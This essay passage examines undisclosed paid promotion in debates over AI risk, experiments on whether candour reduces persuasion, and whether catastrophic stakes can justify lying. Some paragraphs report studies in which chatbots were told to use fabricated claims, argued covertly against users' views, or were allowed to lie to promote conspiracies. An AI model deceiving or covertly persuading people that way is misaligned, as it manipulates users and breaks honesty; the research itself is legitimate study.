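The US Federal Trade Commission requires people paid to promote a product on social media to disclose it, but exempts political messages. The Federal Election Commission has received several proposals for rules on paid political posts and acted on none, according to *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Four states have their own rules, which apply only to state and local races. In California, one of the four, the regulator investigated undisclosed posts by influencers whom Tom Steyer's campaign for governor had paid, but closed the case without fines, according to *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026).

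Platforms' own rules sometimes make disclosure worse. TikTok bans paid political content. One influencer told the Times that he and Katie Porter's campaign had agreed to disclose his payment in the comments, because TikTok tends to remove posts identified as paid political messages. In seven cases, the Times found such disclosures only in a hidden section for comments flagged as potentially offensive.

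British rules reach somewhat further. The Advertising Standards Authority enforces a code that requires advertisements to be recognisable as such, and the code generally treats an influencer's post as an advertisement if the payer had some control over the content. The code exempts advertisements that mainly aim to influence voters in an election or referendum. The Elections Act 2022 covers many of these by requiring paid digital material about parties, candidates, office-holders or referendums to carry the name and address of whoever is behind it.

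These rules only partly cover most warnings about AI. A video that urges Congress to regulate superintelligence, or tells Americans that they must beat China, sells no product and need not name a candidate. In Britain the presenter would probably have to label it an advertisement, but neither set of rules would require him to say who funds the organisation that paid him. Representative Mark Takano's bill of June 2026 would require disclosure from people paid by a candidate or political committee, but it might not cover the nonprofits that run most of the campaigns described below.

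### Sponsored warnings

ControlAI, the British group that campaigns for binding rules on superintelligence, reaches far more people by paying others to make videos than through its own channel. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that all the videos on that channel drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. An episode that ControlAI sponsored on SciShow, Hank Green's science channel, drew 1.8 million.

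That episode, *We've Lost Control of AI*, upset some of Green's admirers. fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025) accuses him of dropping the most important word, "extinction", when he read out a famous one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023. The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The word is also missing from the video's description.

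The blogger's working notes make this look less like a doctored quotation. In the transcript on fromjason.xyz, Green paraphrases the signatories as warning about "addressing the risk of AI" and starts quoting only at "should be a global priority". If the notes are accurate, he changed nothing inside the quotation, but his paraphrase still weakened the claim. The video does warn of catastrophe, but a viewer could still think the signatories had been worried about something much less severe than everyone's death.

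The blogger wonders whether Green wanted to spare people anxiety, wanted to keep them from asking too many questions, or was embarrassed. It is also unclear whether SciShow or its sponsor chose the wording. The omission fits badly with the openness about extinction that ControlAI's Gabriel Alfour demands of people in AI policy. The blogger found the word three times on the ControlAI page to which the video directed viewers, but most of the 1.8 million viewers probably never clicked through.

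In the complaint, the blogger wrongly says that Nobel laureates signed a different statement, which never mentions extinction, rather than this one. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both signed the 2023 statement and won Nobel Prizes the following year.

His better point is that ControlAI financed the whole episode. When a technology reviewer interrupts a video about iPads to advertise a screen protector, viewers can tell which part the sponsor bought. He writes of this episode, "The video itself is the advertisement." YouTube's *Watching videos with branded content, sponsorships & endorsements* defines a sponsorship as a video that a company has financed "in whole or in part", so both arrangements count. The definition doesn't specify who had final approval of the script.

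Sponsors differ a good deal in how much they shape the message. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, sponsored one minute of a video by the YouTuber Tom Scott. In *Nice 1min 80 000 Hours ad on YouTube video*, a staff member describes encouraging creators to use their own tone, but also signing off on the script and the final film. ControlAI was more closely involved in a film by the channel Rational Animations. In *RA x ControlAI video what if AI just keeps getting smarter*, the film's makers say that ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, worked on the script with one of their writers and that the group then gave several rounds of feedback. They also published the script. This is unusually open, though they described ControlAI's role on a forum that few of the film's viewers will ever visit. On the LessWrong copy of the post, a commenter who liked the film wished it had ended with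 general advice about AI risk instead of an appeal to join ControlAI, partly because viewers might feel betrayed if the organisation later disappointed them.

Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he wants viewers to hear a variety of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He doubted that AI would kill us, but he may have believed everything he said in the episode, because it was about catastrophe rather than extinction. But many viewers trust him personally, and would have learned something from hearing that he was less worried than the group that paid for the episode.

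#### Creators on a stipend

The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for experienced creators, required about a dozen fellows to devote 60% of their posts during the programme to AI's effects on society. The quota covered subjects such as workplace automation as well as catastrophe, and The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions no rule about what fellows had to conclude. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mostly about AI and jobs. Someone who follows a creator for her book recommendations and sees her start posting about AI will probably assume that she has become worried about it. That may well be true, but her followers should also know about the quota, and a line in her profile for the eight weeks would be enough to tell them.

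The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, started a fund for creators in 2025. By the spring of 2026 it had paid for 30 projects, and it plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. The institute puts its name to some of this work. For example, SciShow names it as a partner at the start of the description for *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous* and links to the institute's website.

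The Future of Life Institute also runs a campaign called Protect What's Human. According to Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* ("Who is making us anxious about AI", 2026), the institute spent $8 million on advertisements in key states, including one in which a mother talks about her child's suicide. A public-relations firm, People First, recruited creators for the campaign and said it was looking for construction workers, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans. The institute lists the campaign on its website as one of its projects, so anyone who looks up the name can find out who runs it.

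Recruiting ordinary people makes disclosure more important. A teacher's video persuades partly because she seems to be motivated only by her own worry. She may be completely sincere despite being paid for her time, but viewers who don't know about the payment will overestimate how many teachers are worried enough to speak up unprompted. Disclosing the institute's aim matters too. The institute describes its work as reducing extreme risks, but a parent who sees only the bereaved mother could easily think its main concern is chatbots that harm children. The advertisement would then work as a proxy message even if it named the institute.

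#### The offer that Hossenfelder refused

On September 5, 2026, three days before Coxon resigned, the German physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder published a video about being offered money to tell people that AI will kill us. According to Huxiu, the offer came with a high fee from a lobbying organisation that would not name its backers. The organisation had already written the script, chosen the papers she would cite and decided how frightened she should look, and it would allow few changes. She turned the offer down. She also said that other people pay creators to be optimistic about AI, and that most such deals stay hidden.

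Her account is the most serious evidence of concealment on the warning side. If it is right, someone wanted her to perform a fear she did not feel for a client she could not identify, and Keohane, Pielke and Soares would all object to that. But Huxiu found no further trace of the money, so it is not known which group made the offer, and an agency may have been seeking business before it had a client. Her claim that most deals stay hidden is hard for any single creator to know, but it is plausible because other creators have kept emails with similar terms. Kendall Boyle, a TikToker in Michigan, showed the Times an offer for videos on the cost of living which said that the paid-partnership label "will not be included in any posts" and that the group paying would not be mentioned.

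### Paid reassurance

In the spring of 2026, influencers were hired by Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, a political group that is funded by AI investors and executives and opposes strict regulation of the industry. Taylor Lorenz, the journalist who later accused Coxon of fomenting fear, reported on the campaign for WIRED after the marketing agency SM4 invited her to take part and other creators confirmed the details. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from an opponent of the campaign, reprints much of her report.

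At first the influencers praised American AI in posts about family life. One parenting influencer explained how AI helps her stay organised and said it was important to keep building it in the United States. Another told 412,000 followers that investing in American AI would create jobs. Both labelled their posts as advertisements, but neither said who had paid. The campaign then turned to the subject of China, and agencies offered $5,000 for a TikTok video. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* adds that the suggested scripts had creators deliver these points while cooking or looking after children, and that some creators refused.

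The bare "ad" label may have misled people more than no label would have. Someone who sees it on a post about getting organised with AI will probably guess that a software company wants to sell her an app. She has no reason to suspect that a political group paid for the post to influence Congress.

The sample script has a different fault. It begins "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US", then has the creator express worry about her own children. A creator who had known this for years, or had no children, would be lying about herself to make the message sound spontaneous, even if she named the sponsor. The script for Hossenfelder, which called for a look of fear, had much the same fault.

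#### What the tracked links show

A larger operation came to light in November. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* examined shortened links in posts on X. Many of them passed through a tracking address, mycreator.studio, before reaching the promoted page. The address carries a code for the creator and the campaign, and the evidence ties it to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks and sign-ups. Philip Dowdell, who wrote the analysis, found over 80 influencers and at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Most of the campaigns attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended the sale of Nvidia's chips to China. Most of the posts did not mention payment, though one called itself an advertisement and named Build American AI.

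Some of the promoted articles had probably been paid for as well, since the website Trending Politics had filed four of its five pieces in these campaigns as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus".

The links are strong evidence that the influencers had a commercial arrangement, because an unpaid fan would have no obvious reason to use a personal tracking code. They are much weaker evidence of who the client was. Dowdell infers connections to Nvidia and to a group associated with David Sacks mainly from the content of the articles, but a company can benefit from an article it did not pay for. Three of the promoted articles took a cautionary view of AI, so Urban Legend may also have had one or two clients who favored caution about AI.

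Model Republic, which published Tyler Johnston's analysis of the September backlash, is not neutral. It belongs to the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies and had already accused Leading the Future of running a fake news site. The industry ties Johnston found among the loudest accounts are weaker evidence than tracking codes. An investor who posts that AI is safe may believe it, and his followers generally know what he does for a living. Johnston showed that people with a stake in the industry promoted the backlash, whereas Dowdell showed that some people promoting similar arguments were probably paid and did not say so.

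In the documented cases, groups that warn about AI have named themselves to audiences more often than groups that defend the industry. This comparison may be skewed, because most people who trace this money are looking for the industry's, and a hidden sponsor of warnings would be missing from the record for the same reason that Hossenfelder's is. Creators willing to hide that they are paid do not seem to be scarce. NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) describes a sting before the midterm elections in which 35% of the TikTok influencers approached agreed to promote candidates for money without disclosing it.

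### Donors to journalism, and shareholders

People with views on AI also fund some of the reporting on it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for reporters to cover AI in established newsrooms, and it publishes Transformer, the newsletter that interviewed Bengio. Its donors have included Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, were both early investors in Anthropic. These ties are part of the loop that worried Foundation for Freedom Online. A grant does not let a donor edit a story, and without such grants some newsrooms would have nobody to cover AI. But readers of a story about Anthropic or its rivals could reasonably want to know that a backer of Anthropic had helped pay the reporter.

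The industry pays newsrooms too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's article on creators who warn about AI says in brackets that The Washington Post, which apparently published it first, has a content partnership with OpenAI. The note is well placed, directly after a paragraph in which an OpenAI executive blames "doomers" for an attack on Sam Altman's home. Universities also have to decide whether to take the industry's money. In *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money*, the philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor (2026) asks what the social sciences, which are short of funds, would lose by accepting the $200 million that Anthropic is offering.

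Science Feedback's *Partners, Funders & Donors* is a useful model for organisations with many backers. The French fact-checking group lists every source that has supplied at least 1% of its revenue in any year since 2015, including Meta, whose platforms carry many of the claims it checks. The group also says that funders have no influence over what it publishes. Readers have to take that on trust, but they can compare the list with its articles.

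Shares in AI companies are harder for an audience to see than grants. Anyone who looked up Evan Hubinger after he endorsed Coxon's warning could learn that he worked at Anthropic, but people can't tell from an employer's name how much money an employee could gain or lose if its share price changed. It is also hard to guess which policies shares give their owner a reason to support, since a ban and an audit rule could move their value in opposite directions. An employee should therefore mention his shares when he recommends a policy, and say how he expects the policy to affect their value. The same applies to an investor who says that no new law is needed.

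Campaign groups may come to depend on those shares as well. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If much of that money goes to groups that warn about AI, their budgets will rise and fall with the value of a company they are supposed to criticise. Daniel Kokotajlo, who criticised OpenAI after leaving it, already thinks that many people in the AI safety movement may be "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose remedies that would hurt those companies.

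### Whether disclosure helps

People often miss disclosures that content is paid for. For *Going Native* (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed 242 adults a news page containing an article that an advertiser had paid for, and varied the wording and position of the label. Fewer than one in ten recognised the article as advertising. Clear words such as "advertising" helped more people recognise it than vague ones such as "brand voice", and those who recognised it tended to think less of the article.

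Labels have mixed effects on people who notice them. Sophie Boerman, Eva van Reijmersdal and Peter Neijens (2012), in *Sponsorship Disclosure*, tested three-second and six-second notices in a television programme. Viewers who understood that a sponsor had paid remembered the brand better, an effect most advocates of disclosure don't intend. Only the six-second notice made viewers more critical and lowered their opinion of the brand.

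Those experiments concerned products. For political messages, it seems to matter whether people learn who funds the sponsor. Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler (2015), in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, found that the same kind of attack advertisement worked better when it came from an unfamiliar group than from a candidate, and that telling people about the group's donors removed much of that advantage. "Build American AI" and "Protect What's Human" are both unfamiliar names that are hard to object to, so the result probably applies to them, though none of the messages in the experiment were about AI.

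Disclosure can also change how the speaker behaves. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. Each received advice from another student who had seen the jar properly. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. The second group had a conflict of interest, and half of its members had to disclose it. The advisers' average suggestions were as follows:

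| Adviser's pay depended on | Did the estimator know? | Average suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | Yes | about $16 |
| A high estimate | No | about $20 |
| A high estimate | Yes | about $24 |

Advisers who disclosed their conflict of interest exaggerated by about $4 more than those who didn't. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they earned less than estimators who hadn't been told. Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect their advice to be discounted, and because they feel it is acceptable to exaggerate to someone who has been warned.

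A creator who has announced his sponsor could reason the same way, and make the next video a little more frightening or a little more soothing. He has more to lose than the students in the jar experiment, since viewers can check what he says and stop watching him for years. The experiment also gave advisers no chance to refuse the conflict. When Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) gave advisers that choice in *Nothing to Declare*, many who would have had to disclose a conflict avoided it, which improved their advice. Boyle's case is somewhat similar, since she turned down the Michigan offer partly because the agency insisted on hiding the client. A sponsor that insists on being named may lose the creators who would be ashamed of it.

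These results are a reason to make disclosures noticeable and to include what the sponsor wants. A label that fails to do either lets the creator claim to have disclosed while doing little to inform the audience.

### What a sufficient disclosure contains

A good disclosure names the payer and, if the name is unfamiliar, its main backers. It states what the payer asked for and whether the payer approved the script, and it describes the payer's larger aim in words the payer would accept. It also includes the speaker's job, shares or other stake in the subject, and any important disagreement between the speaker and the payer. It belongs in the video itself, near the start, because many people see only a clip and few read descriptions.

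Suppose ControlAI had commented on the SciShow script. Green could then have opened with something like this:

> ControlAI paid for this episode and commented on the script. It wants binding laws on superintelligent AI because it thinks such AI could wipe out humanity. I'm less worried about that than ControlAI is, but I think you should hear the argument.

An influencer who accepted the $5,000 could have said:

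> Build American AI paid me $5,000 for this video and suggested what to say. It's the nonprofit arm of a political group that opposes strict rules on AI and is funded by AI investors and executives.

Each takes about fifteen seconds to say, which is a small part of a ten-minute episode but half of a thirty-second TikTok. A short post could show the payer's name and aim on the screen and link to the rest. Disclosure might mean that the video persuades fewer people, and some of those no longer persuaded would have been relying on the creator's independence.

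Neither statement would help viewers judge whether superintelligence is dangerous or whether China is about to overtake the United States. They need the sources behind the script to do that. SciShow and Rational Animations could list their sources beside the sponsor's name. If a parenting influencer had to look for hers, she might discover that she was given only talking points.

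## Whether honesty costs influence

A creator who names her sponsor may persuade fewer people, and communicators worry that other kinds of honesty also make them less persuasive. A researcher who says how unsure she is may sound incompetent. If she admits that a halt to AI development would delay new medicines, she may lose supporters, and if she says what Congress should do, she may look like a lobbyist. Soares thinks plain speech persuades people, while many who work on AI policy fear that it loses votes. Experiments can settle part of this disagreement, but most of the relevant ones concerned vaccines, climate change or ordinary politics.

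### Stating uncertainty

Giving a range reduces trust very little, according to *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). The paper reports five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 people out of work. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

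| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no detectable difference, but the sentence lowered trust in the number by a full point and trust in its writers by about a third of a point. In the three later online experiments, even the sentence did not reduce trust in the people behind the number. Opponents of immigration reacted to uncertainty about migration figures much as supporters did. In a similar test with 1,531 readers of a live article about unemployment on the BBC News website, a range had no significant effect on trust. Adding only the word "estimated" did no harm either, probably because readers did not take it as a sign of uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public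 trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) tested Covid-19 figures on 10,519 people in an international survey during the pandemic, and a range again did little harm to trust.

These results should encourage AI researchers who are afraid to include caveats, but an unemployment figure comes from a known method and has a narrow range. Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 50% chance of destruction has a wide range and no known method behind it. The experiments also measured trust rather than action, and someone may trust a forecaster but do nothing because the forecast is so vague.

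One lesson probably does carry over, which is that a speaker who has a range should give it. Listeners who hear only that "there is a lot of uncertainty" know to discount the claim, but not by how much.

### Admitting drawbacks

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021) compared open descriptions of a vaccine with vague ones. Petersen, Bor and colleagues tested more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. Openness about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to have it but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to have it, and it left them less trusting and more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

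This is the clearest sign that honesty can reduce influence, but an honest speaker should expect some of that loss. Worse side effects are a reason to be warier of a vaccine, so people who hesitate after hearing about them may be responding sensibly. Similarly, if a campaigner admits that a halt would slow medical research, some listeners will stop supporting the halt because they have learned a good reason to. Honesty doesn't always have this effect, either. When British researchers gave people detailed vaccine trial results, they found no significant change in people's vaccination intentions.

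Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* argues that openness secures the long-term trust authorities will need when they offer another dose or face the next health crisis. That is plausible, but a survey experiment cannot show how people will behave in a later crisis. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* offers weak support. Of 763 people who were hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines, almost 35% said that scientists' and politicians' communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of that group felt that key information was missing. However, people who already distrusted vaccines may have been looking for something to blame.

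### Recommending a policy

Pielke's honest broker avoids recommending a single policy, partly so that all sides can trust him. In 2014 John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University tested whether a scientist who does recommend one loses credibility. They showed Americans a fictional climate scientist's biography and one Facebook post, as one of the team explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* According to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, the 1,235 participants found him just as credible when he discussed policy options, urged people to act or recommended a particular measure. His credibility fell only when he backed new nuclear power plants. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) quotes the scientist Simon Donner, who welcomed the findings but said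 they didn't give scientists a "green light" to speak without thinking about the repercussions.

Joining a protest is a harder test of a scientist's credibility than writing a Facebook post. In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) gave 2,856 Americans a description of a climate protest, either a legal march or civil disobedience. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed the protest or joined it. Joining did not reduce the scientist's credibility, but the scientist's support also did not turn readers against oil and gas drilling or increase their sympathy for the activists.

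Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, did find small drawbacks to activism. In their first study, 491 people judged a scientist who attended rallies slightly less competent and more hypocritical than one who gave public lectures, though no less persuasive. In their second, 636 people thought less of a scientist who practised civil disobedience than of one who only taught and did research, and they also trusted the activist's field less.

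The two results are compatible. Every scientist in Dablander's experiment supported the protest, so the experiment could not measure how much scientists lose by taking a side. Thürmer's participants read about an activist and a non-activist one after the other, which probably made the difference stand out more than it would in ordinary life.

Taking sides in party politics seems riskier than advocating a policy. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* found that learning of the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in the journal and, to a lesser extent, in American scientists generally. Biden supporters' trust in scientists hardly changed.

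An AI researcher can therefore probably recommend safety tests without losing much credibility. Calling for a ban on superintelligence may be more like calling for nuclear plants. Thürmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which climate scientists gained credibility by proposing education campaigns, but not when they proposed regulation and mandates. It is hard to predict from climate experiments how audiences would react to a proposed ban on a technology that does not yet exist.

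### Whether accuracy weakens an argument

Chatbots have let researchers test persuasion on a much larger scale. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models, most of which tried to change their minds on a political issue. The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made.

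The models persuaded people best by giving them a lot of information. A prompt that asked for facts and evidence was 27% more persuasive than one that only asked the model to be as persuasive as possible. It also did better than storytelling or appeals to moral values. But with the same prompt, the share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive methods, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

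Other results from the experiment suggest that the false claims were not what made the models persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the whole experiment, false claims did not increase persuasion once the researchers had allowed for the total number of claims. The errors therefore look like a by-product of trying to produce so many facts so quickly. A human advocate who pads a speech with half-remembered statistics may have the same problem, and could avoid it by preparing better.

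Truth does not necessarily have a natural advantage. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterwards. Later corrections reversed the effect. Instructing a model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

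A rule of accuracy reduces people's influence most when their conclusion is false. Someone who is right about AI risk may lose little influence by following it, but sincere people on both sides think they are right.

### Open and hidden persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared covert with open persuasion among 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, and a third used only the ordinary chatbot. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

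Honesty may not explain the large gap, because the covert chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up, while the open one could spend a whole conversation on it. A fair test of concealment would give both groups the same arguments for the same length of time. The more useful lesson for human advocates is that getting someone to discuss the subject matters a great deal, as Ladish does with his blunt opening line to strangers.

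Two other experiments come closer to isolating the effect of openness about aims, and their results conflict. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people discussed conspiracy theories with an AI model that argued against them. Telling people beforehand that the model would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken its effect, and belief still fell by about 9 points. Removing facts from the model's arguments reduced the drop to about 4 points. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its influence on all 60 British policy issues tested, by at least 2 points on each.

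The topics may explain the difference. People can check a claim about a conspiracy against facts, but judging a policy also depends on values, so they may care more about a policy adviser's motives. Warnings about AI contain both kinds of claim. If the writer openly states a purpose, an account of how agents broke into Hugging Face would probably lose less influence than a plea for a particular bill.

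Many of these effects are also short-lived. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), expert human persuaders moved people's views by 7.3 percentage points and AI moved them by 12.9. When the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, the human effect had shrunk to 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero, and the AI effect to 1.9. If the effect of a skilled argument fades this much within months, so will most of what a speaker gains by hiding a doubt. The exception is when listeners do something lasting in the meantime, such as voting on a bill.

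This evidence about chatbots applies only loosely to people. A chatbot has no career to lose, and its listeners in these studies had agreed to talk to it. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects seen in studies have not appeared in the real world. A senator who hears a warning from a scientist she has known for ten years will weigh that history as well as the argument.

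### Tests that use warnings about AI

Experiments on AI warnings themselves would be better evidence. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts about AI risk. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. The study had no control group, 20 participants were his friends and relatives, and people who are asked whether a text changed their minds may say yes out of politeness. A story about gradually losing control had the highest scores, but the differences between the texts could easily be due to chance.

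Wilson did not vary how honest the texts were, Trippenbach and colleagues compared themes, and Hou and colleagues mainly compared vocabularies, so none of these studies settles whether honesty reduces influence. A direct test would give one group a bare warning and other groups the same warning with a range, with the drawbacks of the proposed remedy, or with an overclaim. It would measure trust and whether people wrote to their representative. Some weeks later, the researchers would reveal the overclaim or report that a predicted event had not happened, and measure both outcomes again. Without this second stage, the experiment would miss the harm that candid communicators most often predict.

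### Crying wolf

In 2023, after hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, some people who shared their fears worried that the warnings had succeeded too soon. If dangerous AI was still more than ten years away, the public would first see several years of useful products and familiar harms. By 2028 the alarm would look silly, and politicians who had supported it would be embarrassed just as the real danger approached. To prevent this, communicators could say that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, that it might well take more than a decade, and that some decisions could not wait.

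Others replied that AI would keep improving so visibly that few people would laugh. So far they have been closer to right, since the alarm in September 2026 was greater than in 2023 and followed real attacks by AI agents. But the original worry was about what would happen if progress was slow, so the past three years have not tested it.

Some critics think warnings of AI catastrophe have already proved false. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world. To prove that charge, a critic needs a warning that predicted catastrophe by a date that has now passed. When one writer sympathetic to AI safety publicly asked for examples, nobody supplied a specific prediction that had failed, though many who saw the request probably shared the writer's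 views.

The closest examples were proposals for regulation. In 2023 the nonprofit The Future Society classed models trained with as few as 10²³ operations as potentially an existential risk if seriously misaligned, although companies had already released larger ones. Regulating a model as a precaution is different from predicting that it will cause a disaster, but someone who hears "existential risk" and then sees people use the model for ordinary tasks like homework may remember the proposal as a failed prediction.

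A warning can also look false because it worked. Programmers spent years repairing the Y2K bug, which threatened computers that stored years as two digits. January 1, 2000 passed quietly, and many people now remember the bug as a panic. An AI risk communicator can guard against this by saying in advance what she expects to happen if people act and if they don't.

#### Forecasts that change

Vague dates protect a speaker from embarrassment but make the warning hard to check. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call him wrong before 2043. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, risked embarrassment by putting a year in its title. In November 2025 its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his own estimate was now around 2030. The project also added a note to its website saying that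 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year, while their median estimates had been somewhat later.

An honest forecaster should revise a forecast in public. The problem shown by the note is that the title had given readers an earlier date than the authors' own median. A subtitle with the range would have been somewhat less dramatic, but it would have left them less to correct. Corrections also spread less widely than the original claim, and DitchAI's countdown uses the scenario's original dates.

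The revision evidently did not end Kokotajlo and Alexander's influence, since people still read and argue with them both. That is weak evidence about readers who quietly stopped listening. A randomised trial of messages about Covid-19 vaccines provides better evidence. People who had read confident claims became less trusting and less willing to have the vaccine when conflicting information appeared. Messages that admitted uncertainty from the start protected readers against this effect.

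#### How many warnings are left

How much a speaker loses by exaggerating depends on how often she will need people to believe her again. Suppose an honest warning moves a listener 8 points and an exaggerated one 10. If the listener finds out that the first warning was exaggerated, each later one moves him only 2 points. Let *p* be the chance that he finds out and *n* the number of later warnings. The totals are:

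honest speaker = 8(*n* + 1)

exaggerating speaker = 10 + *n*(10 − 8*p*)

The two are equal when *p* = (*n* + 1) ÷ 4*n*. With one later warning, exaggeration gains more influence when the chance of discovery is below 50%. With nine, the threshold falls to about 28%. The numbers are invented, and real effects fade and overlap, but the example shows why people who agree about every experiment can still disagree about strategy. Someone who expects the decisive vote on AI next month has less to lose if discovered than someone who expects to be warning the public for decades.

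The calculation also includes only the speaker's own influence. In Thürmer's second study, one scientist's behaviour lowered trust in a whole field, so a researcher who exaggerates may also reduce the influence of colleagues who did not.

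## Whether catastrophic stakes can justify deception

If a vote next month might decide whether billions of people live, exaggerating to help win it can look justified even to someone who hates lying. Leahy and Alfour want people to stay honest even then, but they argue mostly that honesty works better. An advocate who is convinced that a lie would work better in her case needs a different reason to stay honest.

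### The argument for the lie

Most people think that lying is wrong but that preventing a bad enough harm can justify it. Few would blame Yudkowsky for being willing to lie to the Gestapo about a family in his attic. About eight billion people are alive today, so a lie that lowers the chance of everyone's death by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. If lying to protect a family is justified, lying to save 8,000 people surely is too. Someone who makes this argument can accept that lies do harm and that catastrophe is uncertain, as long as she thinks that a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong and that the lie would slightly reduce the risk.

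The weak point is the assumption that the lie would "help a little". If it instead raises the chance of extinction by one in a million, it causes 8,000 deaths in expectation. Enormous stakes make it more important to know whether the lie would help, but they aren't evidence that it would.

People who oppose slowing AI could also argue that the stakes justify lying. An investor may sincerely believe that slowing American AI would let a dictatorship dominate the world, or that every year of delay deprives millions of patients of a cure. By this reasoning, he would be justified in lying about how safe his models are. If both sides accepted the argument, the public would have no good reason to believe either.

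### Four replies

Yudkowsky replies that people are bad judges of when breaking a rule would serve others. In his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he suggests that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they should take power for the good of the group, and then to use it for themselves. He calls this running on "corrupted hardware", because the faulty judgement feels like plain fact to the person making it. He therefore wants a rule against cheating for the good of the tribe, even when cheating really would benefit the tribe. If the rule covered only cheating that *seems* beneficial, people would answer that their own cheating really was beneficial.

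The evolutionary explanation is speculative, but the rule doesn't depend on it. People tend to misjudge in their own favour, and even an unselfish person can rarely predict how a lie will affect politics, which is reason enough for the rule. A campaigner has particular reason to distrust her judgment that a lie is justified when the lie would also bring her group donors and attention.

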